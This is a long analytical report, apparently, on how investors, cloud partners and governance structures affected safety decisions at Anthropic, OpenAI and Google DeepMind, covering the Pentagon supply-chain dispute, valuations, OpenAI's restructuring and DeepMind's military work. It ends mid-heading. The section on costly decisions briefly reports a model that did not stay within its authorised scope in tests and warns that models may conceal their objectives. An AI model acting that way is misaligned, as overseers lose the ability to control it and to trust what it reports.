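US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic was the first leading lab to work with classified information, through a supply deal with Amazon's cloud, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two contested uses. Anthropic could not technically enforce these prohibitions or see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

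In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei explained by email that he thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Defence officials replied that the limits were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal.

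On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree, or he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

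### What contractors had to do

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, and in 2022 the Pentagon chose them and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic would have stopped the three companies from renting it servers or reselling Claude.

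The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. It barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but not in their other business. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Contractors got no such period and had to check immediately whether Claude was built into anything they supplied. Nobody had told them whether they could still use it for tasks incidental to a defence contract.

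Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) reported that other customers were also nervous and were examining how far their own products relied on Claude, although the designation technically covered only certain defence contracts.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had largely abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after the military installed it. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that officials had unlawfully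 punished Anthropic for its speech, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered part of its contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of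 restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts agreed that Anthropic could not tamper with an installed model. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send the military an altered update. Nearly any software supplier could do the same, so the case depended on whether Anthropic's publicly stated limits made an altered update more likely.

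Because the second designation remains in force, contractors still cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

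### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept selling Claude to customers outside defence. Microsoft's lawyers reviewed the designation and concluded that Claude could stay in its products for everyone except the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Google and Amazon gave customers similar assurances by 6 March. Anthropic made nearly half its sales through cloud platforms, so if the three companies had obeyed Hegseth's broader announcement, Anthropic could have lost much of its revenue before any judge ruled.

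Amazon also helped customers move their Pentagon work from Claude to other models on its cloud (Lamba, 2026, *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*). A cloud company that sells many labs' models can keep customers who stop using one of them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people briefed on the meeting and cited in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon declined to comment. Jassy also discussed the dispute with Amodei, but his advice is not public.

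Microsoft did the most for Anthropic in public. On 10 March it filed a brief asking the California court to temporarily halt the designation for existing contracts. Microsoft (2026) warned that contractors would otherwise have to rebuild products immediately, which might disrupt military operations. It also pointed out that the government had never publicly used this power against an American company, and urged both sides to negotiate.

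Microsoft also endorsed part of Anthropic's position, writing that AI should not conduct mass surveillance at home or "start a war without human control". The second principle is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it would allow an autonomous drone to choose its targets in a war that people had started.

In its brief, Microsoft argued as a contractor that had built Claude into products it sold to the Pentagon. The brief does not mention that Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had already invested more than $5 billion but did not go to court in its own name. This suggests that the cost of removing Claude from its products mattered more to Microsoft than the value of its Anthropic shares.

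Amazon's public support came through a trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, which also represents Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI. On 4 March the council wrote to Hegseth, without naming Anthropic, that it was concerned about the use of such a designation in "a procurement dispute". It later joined three other trade groups in a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had not filed briefs in that court in their own names by 20 April.

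Some of the partners' employees went further than their employers. More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

### Why a partner might stay quiet

The cloud companies would gain if Anthropic won, because they owned part of it and sold its models, but they had other business with the same officials. Suppose escaping the ban would be worth $10 billion to Amazon, and a public statement by Amazon would raise Anthropic's chance of escaping it by two percentage points. The statement would be worth $200 million. If it also created a 5% risk of losing $5 billion of government work, it would cost $250 million on average, so Amazon would say nothing even though it wanted Anthropic to win. A letter from a trade group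 is safer, because officials would find it hard to punish every member.

One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make the administration angrier, so silence did not always mean a lack of support.

### What investors asked for

Investors pressed Anthropic's leaders to resolve the dispute. Reuters, citing seven people familiar with the talks, reported that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives and were discussing possible solutions with other investors. Some investors approached their contacts in the Trump administration.

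The partners and investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Claude among all Pentagon contractors. They told Anthropic that they still supported it, and the reports do not describe any of them demanding that it drop the two limits. Several were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Some also thought he could not be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and the customers his stance had attracted.

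The investors were divided over the limits themselves. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six of them. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, and J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but warned that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money. Anthropic had about 270 investors at the time, so six interviews are weak evidence of investor opinion overall, and the largest shareholders were the least willing to talk.

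### OpenAI takes the contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy". If OpenAI's limits only follow existing law, they would not address Anthropic's objection that the law is out of date, even if both companies describe their limits in the same words.

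The agreement weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon now had a replacement. Hegseth had told Amodei three days earlier that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. The State Department soon switched to OpenAI as well. But OpenAI also opposed the designation, and one of its policy staff said the company was working to have it removed. OpenAI had good reason to, since the government could use the same power against it in a later dispute.

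Amazon and Microsoft had invested, or were about to invest, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI became public in the same month as the Pentagon's ultimatum. An investor with shares in both companies loses less when a customer moves from one to the other, so it has less reason to defend the one that refuses the customer's demands.

### Whether Anthropic's restrictions changed

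Anthropic appears to have kept both limits. In October it was still arguing that the Washington ruling exposed companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). It gave up other restrictions only in negotiations before the designation, under pressure from its customer, the Pentagon. The court's account of the talks does not mention a partner asking for those concessions.

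Google and Amazon also announced large new investments in Anthropic that spring, despite its refusal. The announcements do not show whether any partner asked for different terms because of the dispute.

The limits cost Anthropic little in direct sales, which made them easier for partners to accept. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's $19 billion annualized revenue in early March. Claude had also become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The larger danger was that the designation would scare away other customers, and Anthropic told the Washington court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Partners could reduce that danger by interpreting the designation narrowly, without asking Anthropic to change anything. They would not have that option if Anthropic withheld a model they were counting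 on selling.

The Washington ruling may put more pressure on Anthropic to loosen its restrictions than its partners have. The majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as evidence of a risk to the military. If the ruling stands, contractors will have a reason to build their defence products on models from labs that restrict fewer uses, and cloud companies that want their business will have a reason to promote those models.

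## Investor returns, valuations and safety commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic

Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have paid prices that make sense only if sales keep growing quickly, but both companies have promised not to base every decision on profit. Anthropic's investors could tolerate its limits on military use because those limits put little direct revenue at risk, but delaying a new model could cost them much more.

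### How an expected return becomes pressure

An investor who wants 15% a year needs a company's value to double in about five years. At its listing price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others may still receive, so it would have to be worth about $3 trillion in 2031. If investors then valued it at ten times annual revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $300 billion a year, up from an annualized $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its sales would have to grow by about 35% a year to reach that level, or by about 55% a year if investors valued it at five times revenue.

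Investors quickly lower a lab's valuation when its growth disappoints them. In October 2026, some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that quarterly growth had slowed from 145% to 45%. Technology shares in general were also falling, so slower growth probably explains only part of the cut.

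Models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. That share overstates the revenue Anthropic would lose by delaying a release, because many customers who switch to a new Claude model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. But customers can also switch to a competitor, and none of the leading labs has kept the best model for long.

A high valuation makes a delay more costly. Suppose investors expect Anthropic's sales to grow by 35% a year, and a two-month delay pushes every later sale back by two months. The company would be worth about 5% less at any given date, or roughly $70 billion less at the listing valuation. Its revenue over two months is only about $11 billion. If Anthropic caught up within a few months, the loss would be much closer to the sales it had missed.

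Staff would bear part of that loss. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though early employees probably own far more than recent ones. A 5% fall would reduce the average holding by about $2 million. Founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that they might do so in a dispute over whether to delay a model by a couple of months.

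Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. This weakens their selfish reasons for wanting a high share price, but they may still want one so that they have more to give.

A lower valuation also means that a lab must give up more of its shares to raise the same amount, though the difference is slight when it sells only a small stake. A lab that raises $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion gives its new investors about 2.1% of its shares, or about 2.4% if the valuation is a tenth lower. A lab that spends more than it earns faces a greater risk if investors refuse to buy at all, because it could then struggle to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered.

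### OpenAI's investors and the profit cap

OpenAI at first tried to limit this pressure by capping investors' returns. In 2019 it set the cap for its first outside investors at 100 times their investment.

A cap on returns can change which risks an investor wants a company to take. Suppose a cautious plan would make a stake worth 15 for certain, while a reckless plan would make it worth 40 or nothing with equal probability. An investor without a cap prefers the reckless plan, which is worth 20 on average. With a cap of 25, the reckless plan is worth only 12.5 on average, so the investor prefers the cautious plan.

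A cap of 100 times the original investment would rarely have this effect, because almost every plausible return falls below it. Microsoft's cap was much tighter, reportedly limiting it to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits, yet its stake was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025.

Investors had made their funding conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, it had two years to convert its for-profit arm and remove the cap on investor returns, or the investment could become debt. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced that the round it led in 2025 could bring OpenAI up to $40 billion, but that the total might fall to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at risk equaled about eighteen months of revenue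 at OpenAI's 2025 rate.

OpenAI completed the restructuring two months before SoftBank's deadline, and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their value. OpenAI had first proposed to free the business from the non-profit's control as well, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank still paid the full amount it had promised, which suggests that it cared more about its returns than about who appointed the directors.

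OpenAI's restructuring is one of the clearest cases of investors helping to change a lab's safety-motivated governance. But OpenAI's managers also wanted the new structure, and the investors' reported conditions did not mention testing or release dates. The penalties put the most pressure on the non-profit's directors, who had to give up the non-profit's claim to all profits above the cap in exchange for 26% of the company.

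### What directors owe, and who can sue

OpenAI's business is now a Delaware public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, so the directors of both must balance profit with a public purpose and the interests of people their company affects. In its prospectus, Anthropic gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a risky product. Courts rarely overturn an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, and a board can usually argue that an accident would hurt the business. Public benefit status matters more when the safer choice would leave shareholders worse off even in the long run, or when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so generous that the directors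 would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that concern against the price.

The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement would approve. A board could probably defend either a six-month delay or a fairly quick release on these terms. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the meaning of socially responsible AI "really contestable" in Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*.

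Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. In a listed company, those who sue must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Amazon and Google could therefore sue even though their shares carry no votes, and so could a pension fund that thought Anthropic was neglecting safety. People harmed by a model could bring an ordinary claim for damages, but could not sue to enforce the duty.

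Shareholders would find it much harder to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an investor or group must hold 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. At the listing price, that stake would cost roughly $60 billion. The company, the founders' company and the voting trustees can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

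Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its purpose only every other year and does not require the company to publish the report. Listed companies have further duties under US securities law, and investors can sue a company that misleads them. A false statement about safety testing would probably be easier to prove than a poor balance between safety and profit.

On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general required this when she agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring. An investor who lost money because OpenAI delayed a model for safety would therefore have a weak claim against the directors.

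Investors can respond to such duties by paying less for the shares, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some might do with Anthropic. Demand was still strong. Anthropic sold its shares above the range it had set, and they closed their first day of trading 17% above the IPO price, at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

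Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set capability levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them in time. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports on its models.

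Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody if it stopped training while its competitors continued.

Critics saw the loss of an important safeguard. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

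The new policy releases Anthropic from its promise to pause when it lacks a large lead over competitors, which is when keeping the promise would cost investors most. A lab a year ahead can stop for three months and still have the best model, but a lab one month ahead would lose customers. A pause also does less for safety when a competitor is about to release a similar model anyway. Commercial and safety arguments both favour the new rule, so readers cannot tell from its wording which of them persuaded Anthropic.

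Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks before the policy change, so it was not short of money, and no investor is known to have asked for the change. The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on its use of Claude, which was unrelated to pausing. Competition is the best-supported explanation because Anthropic itself gave it. Investors may have contributed indirectly, since a lab that falls behind its competitors also loses the valuation that helps it pay for computing.

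Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. But Sharma notes that if these two officials rely heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risks other companies already create, both the board and the trust must approve the report. A lab under commercial pressure would find that argument especially tempting, so it is useful that the trust can reject it.

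### What Anthropic told investors about safety and profit

In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic warned that its governance could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* quotes the passage. Because it includes "long-term" interests, the warning covers safety decisions that never recover their financial cost.

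Anthropic wrote in the same draft that new models drive customer usage and its revenue. It therefore needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. It also wrote that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments were unclear.

The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. In a separate post, the company said that it used 6% of its research and development computing for safety in a sample week in July. If that week was typical, Anthropic spent about $350 million on computing for safety in the first half of 2026, or 6% of the roughly $5.9 billion it spent on training, research and internal use. Because computing capacity was scarce, the company may have given up more than that in sales. The same machines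 could have brought in up to $2.4 billion at the average rate Anthropic earned from serving customers.

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic conceded in its public prospectus that less cautious competitors might improve their models faster. It also told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

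These warnings protect Anthropic legally. Investors who have read them can hardly claim that a delay surprised them, and would also find it harder to sue if the company's safety measures failed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, some shareholders may be less prepared for an expensive delay than the warnings suggest.

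He also interprets the business plan in the prospectus as centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. If he is right, investors would be funding the kind of accelerated progress for which Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions.

Anthropic's directors may also find it harder to justify a delay in future. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, partly because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. The board could then have a precise estimate of the sales lost by waiting but only a vague estimate of the danger.

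### Decisions that cost money

In September 2026, OpenAI was withholding its newest model while seeking investment at a higher valuation. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. The next day, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 64% above its March valuation of $852 billion.

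OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release that month, so it lost only what the newer version would have added. Investors may also have preferred the delay. Suppose releasing the newer version would have raised OpenAI's value by 1%, or $14 billion, while a serious accident would have halved it. A release would then have lost shareholders money on average if the chance of an accident was above 2%. The same accident would cost them more at a higher valuation.

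An accident could still do harm that shareholders would not bear. If it also caused $700 billion of damage that OpenAI never paid for, directors who counted that damage would withhold the model at any accident risk above 1%. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The developer would then have to pay until its money ran out, and the victims would bear the remaining losses.

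Reputation and liability probably influenced OpenAI's decision too. After the Hugging Face attack and the September training incident, OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend another incident involving a model it already knew to exceed its authority. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In such a case, a company's internal test results could be evidence of what it knew.

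Government pressure was mixed. Politicians from both US parties wanted to slow AI development, while President Trump dismissed the dangers as a "hoax". Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the model, since Anthropic had launched a stronger one less than a week before it became public that OpenAI had shelved its own. OpenAI's search for funding did not stop it from acting on specific evidence of a fault, but the company might find it harder to withhold a model when its tests are inconclusive.

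Both companies have given up less by publicly supporting slower progress. In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Each company promised to let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what its competitors did, but neither promised to slow down alone. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released what it called its best model yet.

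A joint slowdown might even suit the leading labs' investors, because each lab could spend less on keeping up with the others. But if the developers of freely downloadable models did not slow down too, OpenAI and Anthropic could lose much of the lead that supports their prices. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the leading labs' models.

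Anthropic's shares rose in November when it postponed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, since the model would not have earned money for months. They might react differently if Anthropic held back a finished model and missed its sales forecasts. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Until then it will have to raise money from private investors, who can attach conditions, as SoftBank did.

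## DeepMind under Google: a lab that sought independence from its owner

Google has owned all of DeepMind since 2014, so the lab does not have to win over outside investors. DeepMind's founders negotiated limits on what Google could do with their work, then spent years unsuccessfully seeking a legal structure that would have made the lab more independent. Google later merged the lab with its own research group, gave it products to run and licensed its models to the US military.

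### What the founders secured in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. According to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*, the company initially raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, after Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms.

DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity from Google. A year later, Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

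The founders could ask for these promises because they could still refuse to sell. After the sale, the promises depended on someone being able to enforce them. An owner appoints its subsidiary's directors, so it can usually get the subsidiary to waive a promise. The founders could have enforced the terms only if the contract gave them that right personally, and its text is not public.

Outsiders learned very little about the ethics board. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who sat on it or what it discussed. Hassabis had said in January 2016 that the board had convened, and called it "an internal board" that dealt with confidential matters. Nobody outside can tell whether its members ever objected to anything or whether Google listened, though secrecy may have let them speak more freely.

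### The talks that ended in 2021

The founders wanted a stronger guarantee than a board. One idea was a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations for more autonomy were over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that is quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Google's later reorganisations leave little doubt that DeepMind failed to get the autonomy it sought.

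OpenAI wrote the AGI clause into its first deal with Microsoft. But DeepMind's founders were seeking protection after Google had bought all the shares, so any new structure needed Google's agreement.

*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* noted that Google also supplied the lab's computing power and covered its large losses. A non-profit structure would have settled who controlled the research but not who paid for it. Unless Google guaranteed long-term funding, it could have kept much of its control by setting the budget each year. If it did guarantee funding, it would have been paying for technology it could not fully use, which its shareholders would probably not have welcomed.

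DeepMind's main leverage over Google was the threat that its researchers would leave. Suppose Google would have lost 30 units of value by giving up control of DeepMind, and 40 from a mass departure. Google would then have done better to refuse independence unless it thought the chance of a mass departure was above 75%. A mass departure was unlikely in 2021, because few other employers could offer computing on Google's scale and people who left could not take DeepMind's models with them. No company was offering to hire the whole staff, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees in 2023.

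### From research lab to product division

The success of ChatGPT led Google to declare a "code red" in late 2022. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. In Google's announcement, *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, claimed that the changes would accelerate progress and help the company develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

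The merger probably gave Hassabis more power inside Google, since he now led the development of its most important models. But it also ended the separation DeepMind had negotiated in 2014. A restriction on "DeepMind's technology" is hard to apply once the same team builds the models for all of Google.

In October 2024 Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT, into DeepMind, partly to get new models into the app faster, according to TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization*. In June 2025 he put DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in charge of developing AI products across Google. Kavukcuoglu would report directly to Pichai in that role, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

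On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president under Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. The same person would therefore have to weigh a safety researcher's request for more testing against the app's need for a new model.

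Nolan (2026) interviewed three DeepMind engineers for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. They said that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, but DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, and Google could make that change without outside approval.

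None of this shows that Google overruled a particular safety decision. By August its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates, but the engineers blamed a failure to prioritise coding, which suggests caution was not the main cause of the delays. The reshuffle was at least partly a response to falling behind. Kavukcuoglu said in his memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but he also called for "absolute intention and velocity".

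### The weapons pledge

Google's policy changed most clearly on military work. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google abandoned the project and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. The new text calls for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google can now build products that the old wording ruled out if it thinks the oversight is adequate.

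Hassabis defended the revised principles in a post he wrote with James Manyika, a Google executive. Quartz quotes their argument that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should cooperate to support national security. The argument is serious because if authoritarian states are going to use AI in weapons anyway, a refusal by Google could weaken democracies without reducing the number of such weapons. But Hassabis had negotiated the 2014 ban on military use, and he was now arguing for military cooperation. He may have changed his mind as the world changed, or he may have been defending his employer's decision, and his position inside Google makes it hard to tell which.

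In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but that Google cannot control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google therefore has little power to enforce those limits. DeepMind's staff had helped build the models covered by the agreement, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. The 2014 ban, whether or not Google ever formally cancelled it, no longer kept the lab's work from the military.

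DeepMind's leaders could only try to persuade Pichai, whereas Anthropic's leaders could decide for themselves how much business to risk when they refused similar terms two months earlier.

### Protest, resignation and a union

About 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. The letter failed where the 2018 petition had succeeded. It had far fewer signatures, which may be one reason. Google's competitors had also signed similar deals, and the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused.

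Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June after arguing internally against military work for months. Research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Google does not appear to have changed the agreement in response to either resignation.

Google lost more famous researchers for other reasons. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people left this way because of competitors' offers, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich when those labs went public. Google gave some staff large bonuses to stay. Individual departures can therefore raise researchers' pay without changing what Google does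 with their work. Google also keeps a financial interest in the work of researchers who leave for Anthropic, since it is one of that company's largest shareholders.

Some of DeepMind's London staff began a union campaign in May 2026. Their demands include an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They also want Google to restore the 2018 pledge, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* (2026). Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. On 12 November the unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes Google as saying it had acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December a vote was approaching, which would cover 1,200 employees according to Steinhorn's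 *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

Winning union recognition would not automatically give DeepMind staff a say over military contracts. When UK law forces an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to go further. The union's main value might be to make a collective threat more believable, because Google can more easily replace one researcher, or outbid rival employers for one, than do the same for several hundred at once.

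### The case for ownership

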